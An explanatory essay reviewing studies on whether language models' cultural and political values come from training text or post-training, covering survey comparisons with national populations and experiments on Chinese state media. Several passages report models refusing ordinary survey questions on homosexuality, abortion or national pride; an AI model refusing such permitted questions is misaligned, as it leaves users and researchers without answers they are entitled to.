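One motive is that models trained mostly on English make mistakes about China. In 2023 researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology found that ChatGPT described the basketball player Yao Ming as a woman and confused two classic novels. They also objected that it did not refuse political questions about China. Better data could fix the mistake about Yao, but whether refusing political questions would be an improvement depends on whom the model is supposed to serve.

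Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute worries that datasets such as WanJuan give authoritarian states more power over a chatbot's values. Pierson and Wang cite a study in *Nature* in which American chatbots answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers think the most likely cause is the large amount of state media in Chinese text. Because this pattern arose without any official export of datasets, the study doesn't measure WanJuan's effect.

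China's sharing is also selective. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that while Xi Jinping was offering other countries help with AI, regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Foreigners can download a curated collection but can't see most of the court archive. A Thai developer short of text may still benefit from WanJuan, which could improve a model's Thai but also bias its answers about Taiwan.

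Pierson and Wang show that the data is available, but they name no foreign model trained on it. Download counts wouldn't show whether one was, since people download many datasets they never use. Outsiders can test the data's effect without a company's cooperation. A university team could train one small model on Thai text that includes WanJuan and another on the same amount of Thai text without it, then compare their answers.

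### Designing an informative comparison

When researchers can't run the training themselves, they need an affected group, a similar group that the change left alone, and versions of the model from before and after. The standard calculation is a difference in differences:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where A is the affected group's score, C is the comparison group's, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later versions.

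Croatian and Serbian would be a natural pair to compare in the Meta case because the languages are very similar but only Croatia is in the EU. Meta says it has trained on public posts in other regions since launch, although a researcher would have to confirm that this includes Serbia. If Croatian scores rose from 60 to 72 and Serbian scores from 62 to 70, the estimated effect of releasing the Croatian posts would be 12 − 8 = 4 points. A before-and-after comparison of Croatian alone would attribute all 12 points to the posts, including the 8 that came from general progress.

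The calculation assumes that, without the posts, models would have improved equally in both languages. Testing several model versions from before May 2025 would show whether they had been improving equally until then. Croatian posts also help a model with Serbian, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. This should be less of a problem for questions about local matters, such as what people in Split complain about every summer.

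A test of one pair of languages provides only one comparison, however many questions it has. A larger study could compare Danish with Spanish. The pause withheld nearly all Danish posts but only a small part of the world's Spanish ones, so if the posts matter, Danish should gain more from their release. The study could also include other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reports that LinkedIn turned to Europeans' data around the same time.

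Each model version needs a date for its training data as well as its release. A chatbot inside an app can change without notice, so the Llama models that Meta released for download before May 2025 make a better baseline than people's memories of Meta AI. The test has to stay the same across versions. Local people should write the questions and keep them off the web so that no later model can train on the answers. The test should also include questions the posts couldn't help with, such as school chemistry in Croatian. If scores on those questions rise as much as scores on slang, something other than the posts is causing the improvement.

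The Chinese courts may offer an even better test. Wu and Yang report that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the public site between 2020 and 2021, and that the deletions seemed somewhat ad hoc, which makes them closer to random than most censorship. Where researchers had saved copies, they could write questions about the deleted judgments and about similar ones that stayed online, then ask both sets of a model whose developer collected its data after 2021. Worse answers on the deleted cases would suggest that the deletions had affected the model. Equally good answers would suggest that the developer had an older copy, and equally bad answers would suggest that the model had learned little from the archive.

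## Surveys comparing models' values with those of national populations

If a model's values follow its training data, its answers to an opinion survey should resemble those of the people who wrote most of that data. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, using questionnaires that social scientists use to compare countries. The human answers are already available, and the tests need no cooperation from the developer.

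### From a question to a distance

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Interviewers usually visit people at home and ask questions with fixed answers, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers then give a model the same questions and options.

A model may answer a survey question differently each time, so researchers estimate the distribution of its answers. They can ask the question many times and count the replies, read the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to state percentages. These methods can give different results. GPT-4o, for example, could describe a 70–30 split but failed to reproduce it when answering repeatedly.

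The researcher then measures how far the model's distribution is from each country's. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The percentages choosing each option are 10, 20, 40 and 30 in one country, and 40, 40, 15 and 5 for the model. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The running totals for the first three options are 10, 30 and 70 for the country and 40, 80 and 95 for the model. The gaps of 30, 50 and 25 percentage points add up to 105 points, or 1.05. Dividing by 3, the largest possible total, gives a distance of 0.35. The researcher averages this distance over all the questions for each country.

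Some studies use a correlation instead, which is high when a model ranks the questions as a country does. If a model rated every action two points more justifiable than Ethiopians do, the correlation would be perfect despite the disagreement. Others reduce the answers to ten questions to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. Two countries at the same point can still disagree on particular questions.

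A prompt that names no country tests the model's default answers, while one that names a country tests what the model has learned about the people there. Some studies also vary the language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country.

### A correlation of −0.70

The best-known result comes from *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 1,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT to each of the survey's questions and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain and Germany. They were farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

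Atari and colleagues then gave each nation a similarity score by correlating GPT's answers with the nation's average answers. For the 49 nations with the necessary data, they compared this score with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble that nation's. The relationship is strong, but it leaves about half the variation in similarity scores unexplained.

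A test of thinking style showed a similar pattern. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, a model can be closest to a group and still differ from it considerably. On two of the main statistical dimensions of the survey answers, GPT was an outlier among all the nations.

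Atari and colleagues sum up their explanation as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they didn't examine GPT's training data. GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at 0.85 with the nation's human development index, 0.85 with its income per person and 0.69 with the share of its people online. If internet presence were the main cause, the last correlation should arguably be the highest. But the share of people online is a crude measure of how much text a country supplies, so this isn't strong evidence against the data explanation.

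### Wealth, the West and internet freedom

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested the five parts of WEIRD separately. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct to answer 47 questions on social values as an average person in an unnamed country, then measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of people in 64 countries and territories. The model was already old, but newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused more questions.

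Taken alone, each part of WEIRD was associated with a smaller distance between a country's values and the models'. But rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, so Qi and colleagues put all five parts into one regression. Only national income (a coefficient of −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) still predicted a smaller distance.

The researchers call wealth the strongest predictor, and the statistical evidence for it was indeed stronger than the evidence for being Western. But the two coefficients are hard to compare directly. The income coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, while the Western coefficient is only half the difference between Western and non-Western countries, because the researchers coded them as 1 and −1. It is safer to conclude that wealth matters even after controlling for whether a country is Western than to conclude that wealth matters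 more. The model also matched East Asian countries and Russia fairly well, which a simple contrast between the West and everyone else wouldn't predict.

Qi and colleagues wanted to test whether training data explained the bias, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of the data came from each country. They tried three substitutes: the number of internet users, the share of the population online, and internet freedom as rated by Freedom House, an American research organization. The rating covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. The number of users was unrelated to how well the model matched a country, and the share online explained no significant part of the bias. Internet freedom statistically accounted for about a quarter of the bias's association with a country's wealth and a third of its association with being Western.

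This is suggestive because censorship is one barrier that could keep a population's views out of training data. But internet freedom correlates with many other things, including democracy and perhaps where companies find their raters, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Internet freedom also doesn't explain why the model matched East Asia and Russia relatively well, since as a group they did not have especially free internet.

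*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) used the same survey but ranked the national traits differently. It found that GPT-3.5's similarity to countries correlated most strongly with democracy (a rank correlation of 0.42) and much less with wealth (0.17). The study examined each trait separately, and its measure of similarity ignores the order of the options, so "agree" counts as no closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". Which trait seems to matter most may therefore depend on the details of the test.

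### Why comparing countries can't isolate the data

Wealthy countries tend to have more people online, more digitized text and more of the companies that build AI. If a model's answers resemble those of people in wealthy countries, a correlation can't show which of these factors is responsible. Looking at small rich countries, which supply relatively little text in total, may not separate the factors either. Danes, for example, hold many of the same opinions as people in larger rich countries, so a model could match them without having learned much from Danish text.

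The developer's choices make the problem worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never justified". In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders gave that answer, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. If OpenAI had told its raters to reject any answer that condones domestic violence, the model would be closer to New Zealand than to Tajikistan on this question even if all its pretraining text had come from Tajikistan.

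Rules against harmful answers often push a model towards the opinions of richer, more liberal countries. A researcher who sees only the finished model's answers can't separate the effect of these rules from the effect of the training text. Comparing base and chat models can help.

### Chinese models that answer like Americans

Because some models are made in China, researchers can put the same questions to models from different countries. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten American models and ten Chinese ones, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They asked the models 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, gave them a 36-item questionnaire on morality, and compared their answers with those of thousands of Americans and Chinese people.

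All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese also narrowed the gap only slightly.

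A few subjects accounted for much of the difference that Haslett and colleagues could trace. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models.

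Part of the gap on the morality questionnaire may come from how much Chinese respondents differed from one another. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, which can happen when opinions in a group vary so widely that no single set of answers fits its members well. But Haslett and colleagues found a much larger gap for every model than for the Chinese average.

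These results are good evidence that a model doesn't simply take on the values of its developer's country. Even the Chinese government's demand that models embody "socialist core values" doesn't seem to have changed the answers to these questions much.

The results are weaker evidence against the idea that values follow training data. Takase and Honda's samples of Qwen 3's unprompted output were 73% English and 23% Chinese, so Chinese models may also learn mostly from English. Haslett and colleagues suggest two other ways Chinese models could acquire American values. Some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI alleges DeepSeek did, and many developers train for harmlessness in similar ways. Haslett and colleagues can only speculate, because the companies don't disclose their data.

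Even so, a fairly large amount of Chinese text did little to make the opinions more typically Chinese. One possible reason is that the Chinese web is a poor sample of Chinese opinion. Censors remove some views, and people who write a lot online are probably younger and more urban than the average survey respondent.

### Speaking a language without matching its speakers

Being better at a language might also bring a model's values closer to those of the people who speak it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked three Gemma models from Google and three GPT models from OpenAI to imagine how ten random people would respond to a topic. Another model then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers compared the share in favour on each topic with the share among real people.

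Gemma models that were better at a language matched its speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched the population less well.

Danish and Dutch are useful test cases because most speakers of each live in one country. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch. When prompted in Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than they matched Danes. The amount of text online can't easily explain this difference, because there is more in Dutch than in Danish. In Portuguese, none of the models showed an American bias.

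The consistency of a model's answers predicted its match with people's values better than its language skills did. If a model's answers keep changing, they can't correlate strongly with any country's answers, whatever the model has learned. Most pairs of countries also had answers that correlated between 0.7 and 0.95, so a small amount of noise could change which country seemed closest to a model.

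Users can also name a country in the prompt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which this brought later GPT models' answers closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries, though some Western bias remained.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested 2026 versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen on public opinion in 40 countries. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, but they lagged by several years and understated how much opinions had changed. They also rarely reproduced reversals, such as a country becoming more secular and then more traditional again.

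A shortage of information about these countries' values is therefore probably not the main reason for a Western default in the latest models. But this doesn't show that the models learned from the people themselves, because the survey's results are public and the models may have been trained on them. Even a model with information about Egyptians' views may not use it when a user in Cairo asks for advice without mentioning Egypt.

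### Advice for users in ten countries

People ask chatbots what to do about an unhappy marriage more often than they ask them to rate divorce from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas of this kind, such as an eldest child choosing between a job abroad and caring for ageing parents. The prompts covered ten countries and varied the language and whether the user named the country.

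Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score for each country's own values, based on World Values Survey questions. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the survey scores. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan from English-language media, which would mean that outsiders' descriptions influenced the models more than Japanese people's current views did.

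However, the tables also imply a gap of about +0.65 for Americans, nearly as large as the average for all countries. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from a mismatch between the two scales, or from the dilemmas themselves. In most of the dilemmas, the user already wants to do something that the family or community opposes, so a sympathetic answer tends to look individualist.

The survey scores are also unreliable. On one question about authority, China's score is 1.00 and Mexico's is 5.00. If these are the true ends of the response scale, everyone in each country must have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. India's score on women's careers is 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the table. The audit also gives question 45 as the one about divorce, but that question is about respect for authority, and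 Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185 in the same wave. If the audit used question 45, it compared the advice in both marriage dilemmas with opinions about authority.

The scores for the advice alone are somewhat more informative, although the two scoring models' ratings correlated only moderately (0.575). The average score ranged from about 3.0 for India to 4.2 for the United States. The models giving advice therefore adapted somewhat to the user, but their advice was rarely collectivist on average for any country. The audit didn't measure which advice people in those countries would have preferred.

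### Noise, refusals and the Arabic model

A model's position among countries means little if it changes with a slight rewording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models using 30 versions of the instructions, with neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models.

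The noise was larger than the typical difference between models in 49 of 117 valid cases. Changing the tone alone moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer on 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

This is a serious problem for studies that rank models against one another, but less so for the finding that models lean towards Western opinions, because the ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave almost the same answers as Swedes, the variation between models would be tiny and the ratio could be high, but the models would still clearly be closer to Sweden than to Egypt. Every model with a valid position fell on the self-expression side of the map.

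One of the 12 models was AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. If values follow training data, the extra training should have moved it closer to Arab opinion. But AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so it has no valid position on the map. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer. This put AceGPT nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

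The study concludes that AceGPT "does not move toward Arab cultural values", and attributes this partly to the instrument, which reduces ten questions in English to two dimensions. But the conclusion depends on an answer that AceGPT never gave. The study also didn't test the model before its Arabic training, so it can't show which way the training moved it. A model trained on Arabic might also answer differently in Arabic. AceGPT is therefore weak evidence both for and against the claim that training data shapes values.

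Refusals can also remove some of the most informative questions. Llama 3.1 refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, subjects on which countries differ sharply. As developers get better at training models to avoid contested subjects, researchers can find out less from these surveys about what the models learned.

A model's survey answers may also differ from the views it expresses in other tasks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture. The models chose either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. Their choices differed significantly between tasks in 37% of comparisons.

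When asked plain questions, as in most surveys, each of the five models favoured richer countries more than it did on average across tasks. On subjective questions, models from France and China and one from the United States favoured poorer countries overall. Standard surveys may therefore overstate how much models lean Western in everyday use, although a model can favour a country without sharing its people's values.

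### People hidden by a national average

Suppose 90% of a country's people rate an action 3 out of 10 and the other 10% rate it 8. The national average is 3.5, so a model that answers 3.5 matches it exactly but is 4.5 points away from the minority. Comparing whole distributions helps, but a model can reproduce the 90–10 split and still give a member of the minority the majority's view.

Survey samples are also too small to represent many minorities reliably. Atari and colleagues used data with an average of about 1,450 respondents per nation. A minority making up 2% of the population would supply about 29 of them, so an estimate of the share of its members who hold a view would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

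Some of the barriers that keep people's views out of training data also keep them out of surveys. Haslett and colleagues note that the World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes. Daryani and colleagues found that missing questions were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive subjects in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. People who fear their government may also give interviewers the answers they think are safe.

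Where censorship has distorted the training data, it may also have distorted survey responses in the same direction. A model could then match the survey closely while misrepresenting what people privately believe.

### When average opinion conflicts with human rights

If a developer tuned a chatbot to each country's average opinion, the version for Tajikistan wouldn't rule out wife-beating, since most respondents there said it was "something in between" always and never justified.

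Zhou and colleagues looked for such conflicts in five models' survey answers by having three models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The five models are listed here from most to least similar to WEIRD countries, roughly as the study's rankings suggest.

| Model | Answers in conflict with the Universal Declaration | Answers in conflict with the Asian declaration |
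|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models such as Qwen and BLOOM gave answers that conflicted with human rights 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. Compared with GPT-3.5, which they describe as the most WEIRD of the five models, Qwen's rate was only 0.1 points higher and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher. Under the Asian declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate. Five models that also differ in age and ability are too few to establish a trend.

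Some of the violations are also doubtful. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this answer as a violation of political rights, although it could be an accurate description of a country's elections.

People checked 150 answers and found that the judges were 91% accurate. But if about 14% of the answers contained violations, a judge that never reported one would have been right about 86% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that making models less WEIRD makes them more likely to endorse abuses.

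The case against treating average opinion as the target doesn't depend on those percentages. An average gives the majority's view the most weight even when the question is how the majority may treat other people. Tuning a chatbot to average opinion could favour husbands' views of what they may do to their wives, even though the developer is also trying to serve those wives.

One objection to using human rights as a limit is that they are themselves Western values, so the original bias would return. The regional charters that Zhou and colleagues used weaken this objection, because they differ in emphasis but share core commitments to dignity and equality. However, the charters leave many disagreements unresolved and offer little guidance on questions such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad, where local opinion could reasonably have more influence.

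A chatbot can also use local opinion without adopting it. If a woman in Dushanbe asks how to leave a violent husband, a useful answer would account for how her relatives, neighbours and the police are likely to react, and a chatbot trained on very little data from Tajikistan may get that wrong. Agreeing with the average survey respondent about whether the violence was justified would not help her.

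## Experiments that change the training and measure the model's views

Two studies from May 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether models' political views come from pretraining or post-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already influence chatbots through pretraining text. Bladon and Bent (2026) trace models' preferences between countries to post-training in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*.

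Waight and colleagues' *Nature* paper on American chatbots, mentioned earlier, contains six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

### Scripted news in the training data

Chinese newspapers publish scripts from the central government as news. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had attributed to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call all of this "state-coordinated" media and looked for it in the Chinese part of CulturaX, the web text collection that Sahu and colleagues searched for cultural content.

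A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. That is 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also matched Wikipedia by its text, which catches copies on other sites, the ratio was 12.

The share of matching pages depended heavily on the subject. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, but the rate for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of this text.

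Two research assistants compared samples of matching pages and articles. Even among the weakest matches, one judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying and the other judged that 95% did. Most matching pages were not straight reprints, though, and many were composites that shared only some passages with an article. The 1.64% figure excludes ordinary state news and cannot reflect what censors removed, so it probably understates the government's influence on Chinese text.

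OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized the scripts. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced nearly the same last ten. Five models from the GPT and Claude families did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as the models' rates for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

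The models had almost certainly seen some state-coordinated text in training. A model might correctly complete a stock phrase it hadn't seen if there were only one natural way to finish it, but in a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The test can't show how much of this text the models had seen, because the researchers picked the phrases a model would be most likely to memorize.

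### Training a small model on state media

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with different Chinese text:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with a similar mix of topics, years and lengths;
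- general web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text.

The three versions and the original model then received the same post-training, with about 6,700 mostly English examples, so that all of them could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the more favourable one.

If the extra text had made no difference, each version would have won about half of the comparisons. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80% of the comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards.

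All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. This comparison is the experiment's best feature, because an equal effect from general web pages might have meant only that people who write in Chinese tend to be kinder to China. The unscripted articles came from the same kind of newspapers, so the extra effect of the scripts probably comes from the government's own wording and emphasis. However, the topic categories were broad, and the scripted articles may have covered somewhat different events.

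When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After 64,000 training examples, the version trained on scripted news denied this and called China democratic. The version trained on unscripted news also denied it but called the political system a hybrid, while the version trained on web pages still called China autocratic. The pattern was less consistent when the researchers asked whether local elections are fair. The web-page version said they are and claimed that China has a multi-party system, while the version trained on unscripted news listed several problems.

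Scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in languages that share many written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese, and smaller in English. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and drew the same conclusions.

The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted GPT-4o or Claude. The small models were trained on the scripted news last, and recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. Llama 2's original training data included so little Chinese that the scripts made up an unusually large share of its Chinese text. A commercial model's training data mixes the scripts with far more Chinese text on every subject. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training resembles a commercial developer's.

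### The same question in Chinese and English

They couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for a sign of the same effect. A model asked a question in Chinese should draw more on Chinese text, and therefore on state media, than when it is asked the same question in English.

In a preregistered test, GPT-3.5 answered political questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more positive answer in each pair without knowing which language it was originally in. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

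AI judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The more capable model from each company therefore had the wider gap. Some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not about the United States or Britain.

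The gap persisted on 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had actually asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. However, only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, concerned Chinese politics. Nearly half of these asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so slanted answers could reach readers who have never used the chatbot.

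These models date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated several of the tests on models that were current when the paper came out, and posted the results on the project's website.

It can be reasonable for a model to answer differently in different languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 how to take blessings from elders before an auspicious task, it described the practices of several cultures in English but kept to Chinese customs in Chinese. This is only an anecdote, but many people who ask in Chinese would want that, though few would want a chatbot's opinion of the National People's Congress to depend on the language of the question.

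*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because a chatbot can reject a specific falsehood and still describe a government in flattering terms.

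A more serious limitation is that comparing languages can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. If OpenAI's raters had mostly judged answers in English, they could have made the English answers more critical of China and left the Chinese ones unchanged. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The language of the prompt can't explain that difference. DeepSeek's training text might explain it, but so might its post-training, which has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

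### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the language gap, similar gaps should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries and their institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with a press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders.

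The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than English. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models were slightly harsher in the national language. This counts against the idea that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do. The pattern held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and it mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself.

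The study still shows only a correlation, and other differences between these countries could contribute to it. Developers probably do less post-training in Turkmen or Tajik than in Swedish, which would leave the Turkmen and Tajik answers closer to the raw web text. A free press also publishes more criticism, so Swedish newspapers may make the Swedish answers harsher even if no government influenced the Turkmen ones.

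Some languages are also poor proxies for a country. Afrikaans stands for South Africa because most Afrikaans speakers live there, but most South Africans speak something else at home, so text in Afrikaans is weak evidence of how the majority sees its government.

### Models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the chat models that the same companies made from them. Three companies were Western (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four were Chinese. Both versions of a model share their pretraining, so a difference between them should come from what the company did later.

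The models read short stories about clashes between two countries and chose which country acted more justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. Bladon and Bent ran the stories with all 28 pairs of eight countries, swapped the order and the roles, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 stories for which the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

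They report the results in log-odds. If p is the probability that a model favours China over the other country,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model with no preference has p = 0.5, which gives odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. If p is 0.73, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds are +1. If p is 0.95, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the log-odds are +3. Negative log-odds mean the model favours the other country.

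For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the log-odds of favouring China in English were −0.15 in the base model and +2.91 in the chat model. On a single typical question, the chance of favouring China therefore rose from 46% to 95%. The paper reports an 18-fold change in the odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds, and the change was about 21-fold. The table gives the results for the four Chinese models, with the equivalent probabilities in brackets.

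| Model and developer | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven companies, all but Yi, moved their models in the direction one might expect from where the company is based. But Qwen was the only chat model that ended up clearly favouring China.

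Qwen's preference doesn't seem to depend on facts about particular countries. When Bladon and Bent invented country names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral's model preferred Bretherland. An instruction to be as neutral as possible cut Qwen's log-odds on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37, but it still favoured China about 80% of the time.

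### What seven pairs of models can show

Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven base models were near neutral, though all six leaned slightly against China, with log-odds as low as −0.73, or about two to one against. The seventh, GLM's base model, leaned strongly against China. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already mixed some post-training data into it.

One of those six readings, for Mistral's base model, means very little. The method uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answers "A" and "B", and this model assigned them only 0.04% combined. The other five base models have usable readings close to neutral.

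Even for those five, the base model may have absorbed a preference that the multiple-choice test didn't bring out, because a base model only continues text. Post-training might then reveal the preference instead of creating it. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule this out in general, though they think Qwen's large shift suggests that post-training created the preference.

The claim about companies' home countries rests on only seven models. If post-training moved models towards or away from China at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one (p = 0.125), which is above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use. A second test, which also uses the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032, but the sample is too small for either result to be secure.

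The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the size of a preference depended on the answer format. When Qwen could reason for a sentence or two before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84. Its actual choices then split almost evenly between China and the other country, because it tended to pick whichever country was listed second. The chat models from Google and Zhipu became much more hostile to China when they reasoned first.

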